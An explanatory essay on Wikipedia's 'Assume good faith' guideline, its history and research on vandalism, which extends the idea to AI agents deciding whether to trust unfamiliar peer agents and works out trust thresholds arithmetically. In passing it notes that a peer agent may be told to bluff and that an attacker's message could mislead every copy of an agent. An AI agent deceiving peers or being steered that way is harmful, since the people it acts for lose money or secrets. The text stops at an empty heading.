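# Assuming good faith on Wikipedia and between AI agents

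## What does it mean to assume good faith?

"Assume good faith" (AGF) is a guideline for the volunteers who write the English-language Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors who follow it presume that other contributors are trying to help the project unless there is specific evidence otherwise. Good faith here means only the intention to help, so someone can act in good faith and still be wrong, careless or badly out of their depth. The guideline dates from 2004, and other online communities have written their own versions. It addresses the problem of how to treat strangers whose motives nobody can inspect. Developers of AI systems now face the same problem, because systems that browse the web, write code and send messages encounter unfamiliar AI systems.

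Suppose a new account deletes a paragraph from an article about a chemical company. The paragraph cited a newspaper, and the newcomer didn't explain the deletion. An experienced editor who sees the deletion in the page's history can't tell the reason from the edit alone. The newcomer may work for the company and want the paragraph gone. It's also possible that the newspaper later printed a correction, that the newcomer thought the passage belonged in another article, or that they pressed the wrong key.

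Under Wikipedia's Assume good faith guideline, editors presume that a newcomer means well, not that the newcomer's edit is correct. If a newcomer deletes a sourced paragraph without explanation, an experienced editor can restore it at once but should not call the newcomer a vandal. It is more helpful to send a short message saying that the paragraph had a source and that editors normally explain removals, and asking whether something was wrong with it. If the newcomer replies with a correction published by the newspaper cited as the source, editors can improve the article. If the newcomer ignores the message, deletes the paragraph four more times and then removes similar passages from other articles, the experienced editor has evidence of bad faith that the first deletion did not provide.

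### The text of the guideline

In the April 2024 wording of Wikipedia's guideline, assuming good faith means assuming that others are "not deliberately trying to hurt Wikipedia", even when their actions cause damage. The guideline's reasoning is that most people try to help, and that a project like Wikipedia would have been doomed from the beginning if they didn't.

When editors disagree, Wikipedia's Assume good faith guideline recommends that they address bad conduct without discussing motives, even if the motives seem bad, because talk of motives tends to deepen resentment on all sides. An editor who wants to question someone's conduct should provide diffs, which show exactly what an edit changed. Repeated accusations of bad faith without clear evidence can themselves count as a personal attack. The burden of proof is therefore on the accuser, even if the accuser is an administrator, a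 volunteer with the power to block accounts and delete pages.

The presumption holds only until enough evidence against it appears. Editors need not maintain it in the face of obvious evidence, such as vandalism, which is the guideline's example. In less obvious cases, editors must judge how much evidence is enough, and sister projects have drawn the line differently. Wikiversity's *Assume good faith*, a policy on a site for learning materials, lists sockpuppetry (secretly running an extra account) among the actions inconsistent with good faith. On Wikipedia, sockpuppetry can be in good faith or bad. Wikipedians can leave that open because sanctions for repeated violations apply whatever the motive. They can restore an article, and even remove a disruptive contributor, without deciding what that person intended, so in practice the presumption limits accusations far more than it limits measures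 to protect the encyclopedia.

Wikipedia's essay *Be the glue* holds that an editor can assume good faith (AGF) without believing that the other person means well. It denies that AGF is "a matter of mental hygiene" and sees no duty to police one's own suspicions. It treats AGF as a tactic in which an editor acts as though the other person meant well, and either finds common ground or learns by trying that there is none. Essays on Wikipedia carry no official weight, and this reading fits the word "assume" a little awkwardly. But it has a practical advantage, because other people can observe how an editor behaves but not what the editor believes. Joseph Reagle's *Good Faith Collaboration* (2010), a study of Wikipedia's culture, makes a similar distinction about civility. Following the philosopher Mark Kingwell, Reagle argues that a diverse community cannot demand genuine respect from its members,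 but can demand that they treat one another as if they were worthy of it.

The guideline is also easy to misuse. An editor who tells an opponent to assume good faith implies that the opponent has failed to, which is itself an unflattering guess about motives. Wikipedia's essay "Assume the assumption of good faith" therefore advises people to think very carefully before citing the guideline in a discussion. Reagle records a mock law among Wikipedians that the more often a user invokes the guideline in self-defence, the less likely the user is to have been acting in good faith.

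### Intent, competence, accuracy and authority

Much of the confusion about AGF comes from applying it to things other than intent, most often competence. According to Wikipedia's Assume good faith guideline, editors who try to improve the encyclopedia may lack the information or skills to succeed, and others remain free to criticise their work. "Competence is required", an essay linked from the guideline, argues that sincere effort is not enough if an editor's mistakes keep making work for everybody else. An editor who cannot judge sources or understand what others explain may have to stop editing a subject, even though nobody doubts their intentions.

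Assuming good faith does not require editors to presume incompetence. Wikipedia's essay Assume no clue comes close to recommending that they do, since it tells them to assume that people do not know what they are doing before they assume bad faith. This is a sensible way to rank explanations, and probably right about most newcomers, but it has a drawback as an attitude. In a passage that Reagle quotes, contributors to MeatballWiki, an older site, warned that what people assume of others can become self-fulfilling, and that assuming stupidity encourages stupidity.

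Good faith is also separate from accuracy, as the guideline's passage on copyright shows most clearly. Under Wikipedia's Assume good faith guideline, editors assume that someone who uploads a photograph intends to comply with site policy and the law. This is different, according to the guideline, "from assuming they have actually complied with either". The uploader still has to document where the image came from, and others may delete it if the documentation is inadequate. A person who sincerely believes that any picture on the web is free to use can upload one in good faith and still infringe copyright.

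The same point came up in 2016 on Wikipedia's Assume good faith talk page, where editors discuss the guideline. One editor had more than once seen people answer a request for help checking a citation with "assume good faith", as if the request were an insult. The editor objected that it is not. Someone can accept that a colleague added a citation honestly and to the best of their ability, and still want to see the page it refers to.

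Assuming good faith does not give anyone authority, the standing to have their word accepted because of who they are. Many newcomers want others to accept their contributions without question, especially on subjects they know well. Under Wikipedia's Assume good faith guideline, this wish may be misguided and is usually not malicious, but nothing in the guideline promises to satisfy it. Reagle contrasts this with seventeenth-century England, where, according to the historian Steven Shapin, a gentleman's good manners signalled a rank that made his testimony credible. Courtesy on Wikipedia doesn't make an editor's claims credible, but it lets strangers argue productively about what the published sources support. If the newcomer in the example turns out to be a chemist who knows the deleted paragraph is false, the right response is to believe that the chemist is sincere and ask for a source.

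### Where the norm came from

Reagle writes that Wikipedia's advice to assume good faith most likely came from an essay called "Staying cool when the editing gets hot". In October 2002, the essay offered five tips for emotional moments, including to ignore insults and to "assume the best about people". That phrase reached Wikipedia's etiquette page in January 2004. The page named "Assume good faith" appeared that March, and by August a link to it had replaced the older phrase.

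Editors took longer to settle the page's status. Wikipedia's essays bind nobody, its guidelines are rules editors should normally follow, and its policies have fewer exceptions. The first comment on the new page's discussion page, in February 2005, was a proposal to make it policy. In 2006 editors downgraded it from policy to guideline because they could rarely act on a rule about what one person assumes of another's motives. Civility stayed a policy because editors can test it against behaviour. The April 2006 wording was stricter about accusations than the later text, since editors were not to attribute an action to bad faith "even if bad faith seems obvious".

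Erik Moeller, a prominent Wikipedian, gave a different account of the origin. In 2018, while proposing principles for Social.coop, a cooperatively run social network, he wrote that MeatballWiki's page on assuming good faith had inspired Wikipedia's. MeatballWiki was a meeting place for people who built and ran wikis, websites that readers can edit. Neither account is conclusive, because Moeller's is a single line written fourteen years after the event and Reagle's is hedged. Both could be true if Wikipedians took the advice from their own essay and the name from MeatballWiki. Wikiversity's policy suggests some borrowing, because it describes the norm as the principle of first trust, which is MeatballWiki's term.

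On MeatballWiki, assuming good faith was the first of six principles of "soft security", a way of protecting a site by letting people act and relying on others to notice and undo harm, instead of barring entry. Contributors reasoned that people are almost always trying to be helpful, so a community can extend trust first, "confident that occasional bad will be overwhelmed by the good". The other principles included peer review and keeping damage within tolerable limits. One contributor had set up a wireless network in a café and found the logins and content filter more trouble than they were worth. After these were removed, only a few people misused the network. Another contributor, Sean Kleinjung, countered that the potential loss in a café was tiny, and that in many other situations a few bad users could destroy everything of value.

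### Why Reagle thought it mattered

Reagle pairs good faith with Wikipedia's other central norm, the neutral point of view. Neutrality governs what an article says. An article on a disputed subject should describe the dispute fairly without joining it, so that people who disagree about the truth can still agree on a text. Neutrality doesn't govern how those people regard one another. In Reagle's account, that is the role of good faith, under which each editor should see the others as well-meaning and possibly mistaken. He compares the encyclopedia to a jigsaw, in which neutrality gives the pieces compatible shapes and good faith lets people sit at the same table and assemble them.

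His main example comes from the discussion page of the "Evolution" article in April 2005. An editor called Salva31, frustrated that others kept rejecting his changes, complained that they lacked a spirit of cooperation. One opponent answered that Salva31 was guilty of much the same, and spoke of moving such material to a separate page. A third editor suggested leaving things alone as long as Salva31 kept his comments short and on topic. Then a graduate student in biology admitted being "pretty uncivil" to Salva31, who thanked the student and apologised for helping to escalate the argument.

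One reason a community would need a norm to produce exchanges like that one is that people tend to blame other people's failures on character and their own on circumstances, a bias psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Strangers communicating by text can easily make this error, and a standing instruction to presume good intent helps counter it. Reagle cites a study of collaboration by email in which Catherine Cramton found that members of successful groups typically gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Some of the less successful groups turned hostile and others were too diplomatic, which fits the guideline's insistence that assuming good faith still allows criticism.

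This evidence is only suggestive. Groups that are doing well may find it easier to be charitable, so the causation in Cramton's finding could partly run the other way. Reagle worked from Wikipedia's own pages and mailing lists, which cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of software that keeps old versions of a page and makes most mistakes easy to undo. He argues that the software cannot be the whole explanation, since a wiki with identical features could just as easily fill up with abuse and half-finished rubbish. Editors also fell short of the written norms. In a large poll of English Wikipedians in 2009, almost everyone thought the community too harsh on new users, and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, reviewing the book for Jotwell, observed that editors sometimes honoured both norms "only in the breach".

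### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and run it in a loop. Each time, the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. An agent asked to correct a date in an encyclopedia could look up a source, edit the article and answer an objection on the discussion page. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

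A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner. Examples include a company's agents dividing up a programming job, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a price, and two agents with different principals editing the same page. An agent's peer agents are the other agents it deals with in such a system, except any agent that is its principal.

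*Assuming Good Faith Online* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a 2017 finding by Tsvetkova and colleagues that Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits automatically, often undo each other's edits in "sterile 'fights'" that can go on for years. These bots were meant to support the encyclopedia, and none of them meant any harm. Goldman remarks that bots cannot "assume" good faith, which is true of a program with a fixed list of rules. But a developer can give a modern AI agent the guideline's advice in ordinary language, and the agent can ask a peer why it made an edit before undoing it. The presumption can work as a rule about how to act, whether or not an AI model has intentions in the human sense. The practical issue is whether the peer, or whoever directs it, is working towards the shared task or trying to exploit it.

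An AI agent that assumed good faith would start by cooperating with a peer it had never met and could not verify, and would change course in response to evidence. The distinctions that Wikipedians drew would still apply. The agent could presume that a peer means to help and still check the peer's figures, doubt its skill and decline its orders, since only the agent's own principal has the standing to give orders.

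Goldman's wider argument is a reason for caution. He thinks good faith was a fair assumption on the early internet because its users were few and similar, often met again, and could usually be identified. The assumption stopped being safe as those conditions disappeared, and he concludes that anyone launching an online service today must expect bad actors. Two agents meeting for the first time may have none of the early internet's advantages. Their mistakes may also be harder to undo than those on Wikipedia. The editor who misjudged the newcomer can restore a paragraph in seconds, but an agent that has sent a stranger money or a password may have no way to take it back.

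## When is it reasonable to trust a stranger before there is any evidence?

It can be reasonable to trust a complete stranger if most strangers mean well and a mistake would do little harm. If a mistake could be ruinous, suspicion is more reasonable, even when bad actors are rare. Philosophers who study presumptions have explained why people need a rule for deciding without evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how sure they have to be that a stranger means well.

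### Presumptions as rules for action

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed presumptions in *On Presumption* (1983), mostly through their use in law. She treats a presumption as an instruction about what to do while a question is still open. Whenever one fact holds, people should act as though a second fact holds too, until they have good enough reason to think it false. She called this last condition the "rebuttal clause", according to *Legal argumentation constitutional interpretation and presumption of constitutionality* (2006). For example, a court may presume a long-missing person dead so that the family can settle the estate, even though it hasn't found out what happened to that person. Assume good faith (AGF) is a rule of the same form.

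Ullmann-Margalit justified presumptions in two stages. The first shows that people have to act before they can settle the question. A jury cannot wait indefinitely for better evidence, and an editor who finds an unexplained deletion must either restore the paragraph or leave it out. Because the need to act would support a presumption of guilt as well as one of innocence, the second stage defends the chosen rule against its opposite. This defence can appeal to probability, if the presumed fact is usually true, or to values, if the rule's mistakes are less serious than those of its opposite.

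The presumption of innocence is usually defended on the ground that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Many people would think this even if most defendants were guilty. Some legal scholars disagree with this defense. *The presumption of innocence* offers a "deflationary account" that treats it as purely a rule about who has to prove what, and does not justify it by the value of protecting the innocent. *Putting the 'presumption' back in the 'presumption of innocence'* draws on Ullmann-Margalit to argue that it can be a presumption in the full sense. Assuming good faith is easier to defend than either version of the presumption of innocence, because if most Wikipedia editors are trying to help, the assumption is also likely to be true of any given editor.

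Ullmann-Margalit later applied the idea to trust itself in *Trust, Distrust, and in Between* (2001). She pointed out that a person may have no sufficient reason either to trust or to distrust somebody, and that such cases call for a presumption. She doubted that distrust was the safer choice, which some writers on trust seemed to take almost for granted. A general presumption should also be judged over many encounters, since people adopt one partly to avoid working out every case from scratch. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, list presumptions among the strategies that reduce both the burden of individual decisions and the risk of getting them wrong.

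### How likely must good intentions be?

Let p be the chance that a stranger means well, so that the chance of meeting a bad actor is 1 − p. Let b be the gain from trusting a well-meaning stranger and L the loss from trusting a bad actor. Both are measured against turning the stranger away, which counts as zero. The average result of trusting is then

pb − (1 − p)L.

Trust pays on average when this is above zero, which means that pb must be greater than L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + b) > L, and therefore

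p > L/(L + b).

The numbers in the table are invented, and b is 10 throughout. A loss of 2 might stand for a vandalised paragraph that another editor soon restores, a loss of 40 for several days of wasted work, and a loss of 5,000 for money that an AI agent has sent to a fraudster and cannot recover.

| Loss from a bad actor (L) | Trust if p is above | Bad actors per 100 well-meaning strangers at break-even | Average result of trusting when p is 0.95 |
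|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 500 | +9.4 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 25 | +7.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.2 | −240.5 |

The same population of strangers, 95% of them well-meaning, is safe enough to trust in the first two cases and far too dangerous in the third. Making harm easier to reverse reduces the loss, and halving the loss has the same effect on the decision as halving the number of bad actors per well-meaning stranger. Wikipedia relies heavily on keeping the loss small, since editors can undo most bad edits quickly.

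The threshold applies to a particular act of trust, so an agent does not need to decide whether a stranger is trustworthy in general. It could accept a peer's suggested correction to a date and refuse the same peer's request for a password, without changing its estimate of the peer's intentions. When the loss is 2, even a 30% chance that the stranger means well is enough. *As if trust* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2024) describes something similar among people, who may decide to act as if they trust someone even when they have good reasons for distrust, because the extra risk may be worth taking.

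Developers of automated systems have also had to choose a starting estimate. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) suggests that an agent with no experience of another might assign it a trust value of 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether the agent is trusting, neutral or untrusting by nature. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) says that simple technical systems often have to start from a 50-50 guess. Applying the threshold to that guess means refusing every deal in which the possible loss is greater than the possible gain. If 95% of strangers are well-meaning, that would rule out many worthwhile deals.

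### How evidence rebuts the presumption

Suppose again that 95% of strangers mean well, and that each warning sign is ten times more likely to come from a bad actor than from a well-meaning stranger. Before any warning sign, the odds that a stranger means well are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. One sign divides those odds by ten, leaving 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66%. A second sign leaves 0.19 to 1, or about 16%.

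If the loss from a bad actor is only 2, it is reasonable to keep trusting after the first bad sign and stop after the second, when the chance that the stranger means well falls to 16%, just under the 17% threshold. If the loss is 40, one bad sign is enough to stop. If the loss is 5,000, the stranger was never above the threshold and needs evidence in their favour. Passing an identity check that well-meaning strangers pass ten times as often as bad actors do would raise the odds that the stranger means well from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, which is still short of the 500 to 1 required. A second, independent check of the same quality would be enough.

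Repeated warning signs add less evidence when they are not independent. If a newcomer deletes the same paragraph twice because they never noticed the discussion page, both deletions have the same innocent explanation, so the second should count for much less than the first. That explanation becomes harder to believe if the newcomer then removes similar passages about the same company from other articles.

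Many apparent warning signs are also much weaker than ten to one. In *When to believe lies*, an article for IAI, the communication researcher Timothy Levine reports that people in hundreds of lie-detection experiments were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. If that accuracy applied equally to truths and lies, people would be only about 1.2 times likelier to suspect a liar than an honest person, so their suspicion would reduce a 95% chance of honesty to about 94%. An editor who finds a newcomer's tone suspicious should probably give that feeling about the same weight.

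At the other extreme is a policy that *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* calls "damnation", under which a single broken promise makes an agent completely untrustworthy. This could make sense for an agent that handles irreversible payments, but on Wikipedia it would exclude many well-meaning people who make mistakes. A starting value of exactly 1 has the opposite problem, because no finite amount of evidence can lower it in the odds calculation. A starting value of 0 likewise can't be raised, so neither is a rebuttable presumption.

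Trusting someone can also be a way to get evidence. *Socio-inspired ICT* (2013) quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta's argument that people who never act as if they trust "shall never find out" whether trust was warranted. Suppose that 70% of strangers act in good faith, and that a full deal gains 10 with one of them but loses 40 with a bad actor. A full deal with a random stranger would lose 5 on average, while a trial at a tenth of the size would lose only 0.5. If every bad actor cheated in the trial, full deals with the rest would then gain an average of 7 per stranger tried. A small trial is good at exposing people who cheat whenever they can, but rather poor at exposing patient bad actors, who behave well in the trial and cheat later for a larger prize.

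### Can trust make a stranger trustworthy?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the stranger's intentions are fixed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) that trusting people can change their intentions by giving them a reason to be trustworthy. If he is right, it could be reasonable to trust someone who starts slightly below the threshold. With a loss of 40, a 75% chance of good intentions is not enough. If being trusted made a quarter of the would-be exploiters trustworthy, the chance would rise to about 81%, which is enough.

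Pettit set out the mechanism again in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), where he distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Pedestrians rely on drivers to stop at a crossing much as they rely on a bridge to hold. Trust, in Pettit's sense, also requires letting the other person see the reliance and expecting that this will give them an extra reason to prove reliable. That reason may come from loyalty, virtue or seeing the long-term benefits of cooperation. Where these are missing, he thinks the desire for esteem can replace them. People want others to think well of them, and taking a risk on someone shows a good opinion of them more convincingly than words could. If they let the person who trusted them down, they would lose that person's good opinion and that of any witnesses.

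If everyone believed that others trusted them only to exploit their desire for esteem, an act of trust would no longer express a good opinion of them. Pettit answers that people habitually explain one another's behaviour by character, a tendency known as the fundamental attribution error, so they continue to take trust as a sign that someone believes in their character. This answer is less convincing for AGF than for ordinary trust, because AGF is a published rule that applies to every newcomer. Someone who has read the guideline has little reason to take an editor's patience as a personal compliment, although they can still lose the editor's goodwill by abusing it.

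Pettit himself denied that trust of this kind can rationally develop between people who know each other only through the internet. They cannot see each other's faces, watch each other among mutual acquaintances, or keep a dependable record of someone who may come back under another address. He compared them to wearers of the ring of Gyges, which makes its owner invisible in a story Plato retells. Everyone knows that nobody online has grounds for a good opinion of anyone else, he argued, so trusting someone cannot convey a good opinion of them, and the person who trusts looks like "the idiot or the trickster". Pettit did allow that an online persona may earn trust over time. This exception seems to fit a long-established Wikipedia account with a public record of edits fairly well, but not a new account that has just deleted a paragraph.

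Pettit's mechanism would work on an AI agent only if the agent recognised that another party was relying on it and cared about that party's good opinion, or at least behaved as if it did. A language model trained on human writing may well respond to trust with thanks and reassurance, but that would not show that the trust had changed what it did next. If the agent keeps no memory of the encounter and nobody else records it, it also has no reputation to lose. Concern for esteem might still influence a company that does not want to be known for dishonest agents, but only if victims can trace an agent to the company. Without evidence that a particular kind of agent behaves better when others trust it, Pettit's argument is no reason to raise p.

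Pettit thinks reliance can still be perfectly rational online. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes a similar idea, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo's "e-trust", in which artificial agents choose the option they calculate is best for their goals, without the psychological side of human trust. The threshold requires only this kind of reliance.

An opening offer of trust might also help for a reason unrelated to esteem. Ullmann-Margalit (2002), in *Trust Out of Distrust*, distinguishes two kinds of mutual distrust. In "hard" distrust, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. In "soft" distrust, each side is willing to cooperate if it can count on the other to do the same. She argues that trust is possible as long as the parties are unsure which kind they face. An AI agent could meet this condition more easily than Pettit's. Two agents that want to finish a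 shared piece of code may both hold back out of caution, and one can end the stalemate by going first.

### Is it right to believe people by default?

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary of his own theory, Levine argues that people normally believe one another without considering that they might be hearing a lie, and begin to doubt only when something triggers suspicion. He first saw the pattern as a graduate student, in an experiment with Steve McCornack that they published in 1990. Even participants they had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief. Levine initially put this down to flawed or lazy thinking, but he now considers it useful, because communication could not function without it and because most people are honest most of the time.

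If 95% of statements are honest, someone who believes all of them will be right 95% of the time, far more often than someone who judges each statement with the 54% accuracy found in the experiments. This supports Levine's case for believing people by default, but only up to a point, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A bank customer who believes 95 honest callers and five fraudsters is right 95% of the time and could still lose all their money. Levine accepts that the default leaves people vulnerable to occasional deceit, and his theory is better support for a high value of p than for trusting people whatever the stakes.

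Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue from research on economic games that people trust one another partly because they feel they ought to, and only partly out of rational self-interest. If so, how often people trust strangers is weak evidence of how trustworthy strangers are.

Levine's argument depends on most speakers being honest, on liars having a motive that sets them apart, and on listeners noticing when something is wrong. His evidence comes from humans and doesn't automatically apply to AI agents. An agent's honesty depends on its training and instructions, and a seller may have told its agent to bluff. A language model can also say something false without aiming to deceive, so an honest agent may still be a poor source.

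Human strangers mostly decide for themselves whether to lie, and a few liars do not make everyone else less honest. But thousands of copies of one AI agent may share the same instructions and faults. If the developer changes the model, or an attacker finds a message that misleads it, all the copies can become less trustworthy at once. A long record of honest dealings with such agents is therefore less reassuring than the same record spread over thousands of people. An agent that deals with them would do better to assume good faith deliberately, as Wikipedians do, than to copy the human habit of trusting people without thinking to doubt them.

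### How an open door changes who comes in

The main objection to trusting by default is that p can change. Once people know that a site or an agent trusts strangers, those who want to exploit that trust have a reason to seek it out. Goldman's account of the early internet describes such a change.

Suppose 95 of 100 strangers are well-meaning, and trusting a stranger gains 10 if they are well-meaning and loses 40 if they are not. Trusting all of them gains 950 and loses 200, for a net gain of 750. If the policy then attracts more bad actors while the number of well-meaning strangers stays the same, it still has a net gain of 30 with 23 bad actors, but a net loss of 10 with 24. The threshold is still 0.80, but the relevant p is the share of well-meaning strangers after the policy becomes known. Someone who measured that share beforehand would have found 95% and wrongly concluded that the policy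 had a wide margin of safety.

How far p falls depends on the bad actors' incentives. They will keep coming as long as the average gain from an attempt outweighs the effort and expense, and p may drop below the threshold before that changes. An attempt by an AI agent may take almost no effort or money, because its operator can run many copies at once. A low loss gives some protection. With a loss of 2, the gains from the same 95 well-meaning strangers would cover the damage from 475 bad actors. Harm that others can easily undo is also often not worth committing, although a spammer may profit from a link that an editor can remove in seconds.

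Bad actors also learn what arouses suspicion and avoid it. Suppose each remaining warning sign were only twice as likely to come from a bad actor as from someone acting in good faith, instead of ten times. A stranger who started with a 95% chance of acting in good faith would still have about an 83% chance after two signs. The presumption of good faith would therefore be harder to rebut when fewer strangers deserved it.

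This doesn't justify checking everyone. Checks cost money and take time, and some well-meaning strangers will leave before completing them. If a stranger has a 95% chance of meaning well before any evidence, even a perfect check is worth at most 0.1 per stranger when the loss is 2, and at most 2 when the loss is 40. When the loss is 5,000, it is worth up to 9.5, because the only sensible alternative is to turn everyone away. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* describes a cheaper option for agents that depend on one another, which is to verify only a sample of what the other party delivers. An unpredictable sample also makes cheating less profitable, which discourages some bad actors from coming at all. Sampling offers little protection to an agent that could lose everything in a single unchecked transaction.

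## How does Wikipedia limit the harm that bad actors do?

Wikipedia lets almost anyone change almost any article immediately, and limits the harm mainly by making bad changes easy to find and undo. This keeps the possible damage low enough that editors can trust nearly everyone at first. Programs and volunteers remove much of the vandalism within minutes, and administrators block people who persist. These measures protect articles better than people, and they require a lot of unpaid work.

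### Why undoing costs less than doing

These defences are based on soft security. *MeatballBackgrounder*, a short history of MeatballWiki, describes two devices that the site's contributors thought could solve almost every problem on a wiki. These are a public log of all changes and a rule that anybody can reverse any change, including somebody else's reversal. The contributors preferred them to "hard" security, in which software stops people from entering or acting, because code cannot distinguish an attack from a mistake and nobody can argue with it.

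Undoing an edit usually takes less effort than making it. Someone might spend twenty minutes inventing a plausible paragraph about a bridge, and an editor can revert it (restore the page's earlier version) in seconds. The advantage is smaller against crude vandalism, since deleting a whole article also takes seconds. The outcome then depends on which side has more people and more patience. Contributors to MeatballWiki expected the defenders to win eventually because more people want to fix a site than to damage it, and neither side can do anything permanent.

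Finding a bad edit takes much more work than undoing it. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) assumed that a person needs about 30 seconds to judge whether an average edit is damaging. At the 280,000 edits a day they observed, checking every edit once would take more than 2,300 hours of work daily. Most of Wikipedia's defences reduce that work by sorting edits so that people can focus on the suspicious ones.

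### One act of vandalism, from the edit to the block

Suppose someone with a new account replaces the opening of an article about a bridge with an insult to a classmate. Before saving the edit, Wikipedia's software checks it against the edit filters, which are rules that experienced volunteers write to catch known patterns of abuse. A rule might cover new accounts that delete most of a long article. Depending on the rule, the software records the edit for review, warns the person making it, or refuses to save it. The rules apply equally to vandals and clumsy beginners, so volunteers have to write the strictest ones narrowly. The insult contains no swear words and matches no rule, so the software saves the edit.

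Within seconds of an edit, a program called ClueBot NG estimates how likely the edit is to be vandalism. Its volunteer developers trained it on edits that people had already sorted into vandalism and legitimate work. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the program reverts the edit and leaves a message explaining how to report a mistake. The developers set the threshold high and accept that a lot of vandalism will get past it. Priedhorsky and colleagues classed about 5% of the revisions they studied as damaged. At that rate, 266,000 of 280,000 daily edits would be sound. A program that wrongly reverted 1% of those would undo 2,660 sound edits a day, many of them by newcomers.

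If the insult scores just under the threshold, it stays on the page until a person finds it. ORES, a machine-learning service that the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015, helped the volunteers who patrol the list of recent changes. It estimated separately whether an edit was damaging and whether its author meant well, so volunteers could pick out people who were probably doing harm by accident and offer them help.

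Other editors may find the insult through a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose changes they want to know about. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, asked a small sample of frequent users how they watched pages. These users closely checked edits from unfamiliar names and addresses, partly because a stranger might be a vandal and partly because a newcomer might not know the site's standards. Assuming good faith allows such checks, but unfamiliarity was poor evidence of malice, since the researchers found no clear connection between anonymity and vandalism. One person without an account edited the article on capitalism 55 times in seven months, and later editors kept the work.

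A patroller now reverts the insult and warns the newcomer. Wikipedia's standard warnings have four levels. At the first, the editor assumes that the person meant well and suggests somewhere to practise. At the second, the editor makes no assumption either way. At the third, the editor assumes bad faith and tells the person to stop, and the fourth is a final warning. The editor who chooses the warning therefore initially decides whether to keep presuming good faith. If someone posts insults on four articles in a row, editors will usually stop presuming it within minutes, and they can skip levels when the malice is obvious.

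A patroller cannot impose a penalty. If the insults continue, the patroller reports the account to an administrator, who reviews its edits and decides whether to block it. A blocked person can still read Wikipedia but cannot edit articles. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators in doubt should ask colleagues for advice instead of blocking, and should take special care with beginners, whose ignorance of the rules can look like disruption. A block that was justified a short time ago may no longer be justified if the person has stopped. A ban, by contrast, is a formal prohibition on some or all editing under Wikipedia's banning policy. It can come from a consensus of the community or from the Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that rules on serious disputes. Administrators can use a block to enforce a ban.

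If the vandal's friends then continue from a dozen other accounts, blocking them one at a time may be too slow. An administrator can protect the article for a few days so that new accounts cannot edit it. This stops the insults, but it also prevents newcomers from correcting the length of the bridge.

### How long damage lasts and how many readers see it

Viégas and colleagues made the first well-known measurements of vandalism on Wikipedia, using every version of every English article up to May 2003. They could not define vandalism exactly, so they counted mass deletions, which they defined as versions at least 90% smaller than the largest earlier version of the page. They left out redirects and edits by administrators. Many of the deletions they counted still seemed well intentioned, so they also counted only those that left text containing a particular obscenity. All 47 of those looked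 plainly malicious.

| Kind of version | Number | Median time on the site | Mean time on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 618,502 | 90.4 minutes | 22.3 days |
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 days |
| Mass deletions with an obscenity | 47 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 days |

Half of the mass deletions were repaired in less than three minutes, but the average was over a week because a few lasted a very long time. An empty page is also among the easiest kinds of damage to notice. Three judges working with Priedhorsky and colleagues later sorted 308 incidents of damage by type and classed only 9% as mass deletions. Just over half involved nonsense, 28% offensive text and 20% misinformation, with some incidents counted under more than one type.

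Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated how often readers saw damaged articles, which matters more than how long the damage lasted. They counted a version as damaged if an anti-vandalism tool later restored an earlier version, or if an editor did so and left a comment that suggested they were repairing vandalism. To estimate past readership, they scaled server logs from April and May 2007 to match Wikipedia's earlier size and traffic. They estimated that readers viewed articles 51 billion times between September 2002 and October 2006, and that 188 million of those views, or about one in 270, were of a damaged version. In October 2006 the figure was closer to one in 150.

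In 42% of incidents, somebody repaired the damage before it had received more than one estimated view. Another 11% lasted beyond 100 views, and 0.06%, or 1,260 incidents, lasted beyond 10,000. In the worst case, the article "Message" was blank for 35 hours in early 2006 and received about 120,000 views. It was the top Google result for its title, but people edited it only about once every 19 days, so perhaps none of its tens of thousands of readers knew how to fix it. Across the site, the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edited it, so a popular page can be poorly guarded.

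These estimates probably miss some damage. In a sample of reverted versions that the judges checked, the automatic method found 62% of the damaged ones, and 77% of the versions it flagged were damaged. More seriously, the method could only find damage that somebody had already reverted. It counted a false date that nobody noticed as a sound edit, along with any hoaxes that were still undetected when the data ended. The figures are good evidence that Wikipedia deals quickly with obvious vandalism, but much weaker evidence about how it handles careful lies.

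The chance of seeing a damaged page grew exponentially until June 2006, then dropped sharply. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought that new anti-vandalism bots were responsible for the drop, but they had only a few months of data. Better evidence came from a natural experiment, when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011 and was offline for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared repair work during these outages with repair work when the bot was running.

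Reverting edits took almost twice as long overall while ClueBot NG was down. A smaller proportion of the edits made in those periods was reverted at the time, but people and other programs eventually reverted the ones that had been missed. So the defences overlapped enough that losing the most active program delayed reverts but did no permanent damage. Volunteers would also have had more work, and an outage of a few weeks is too short to show how long they could have kept it up.

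### Two decades of blocks

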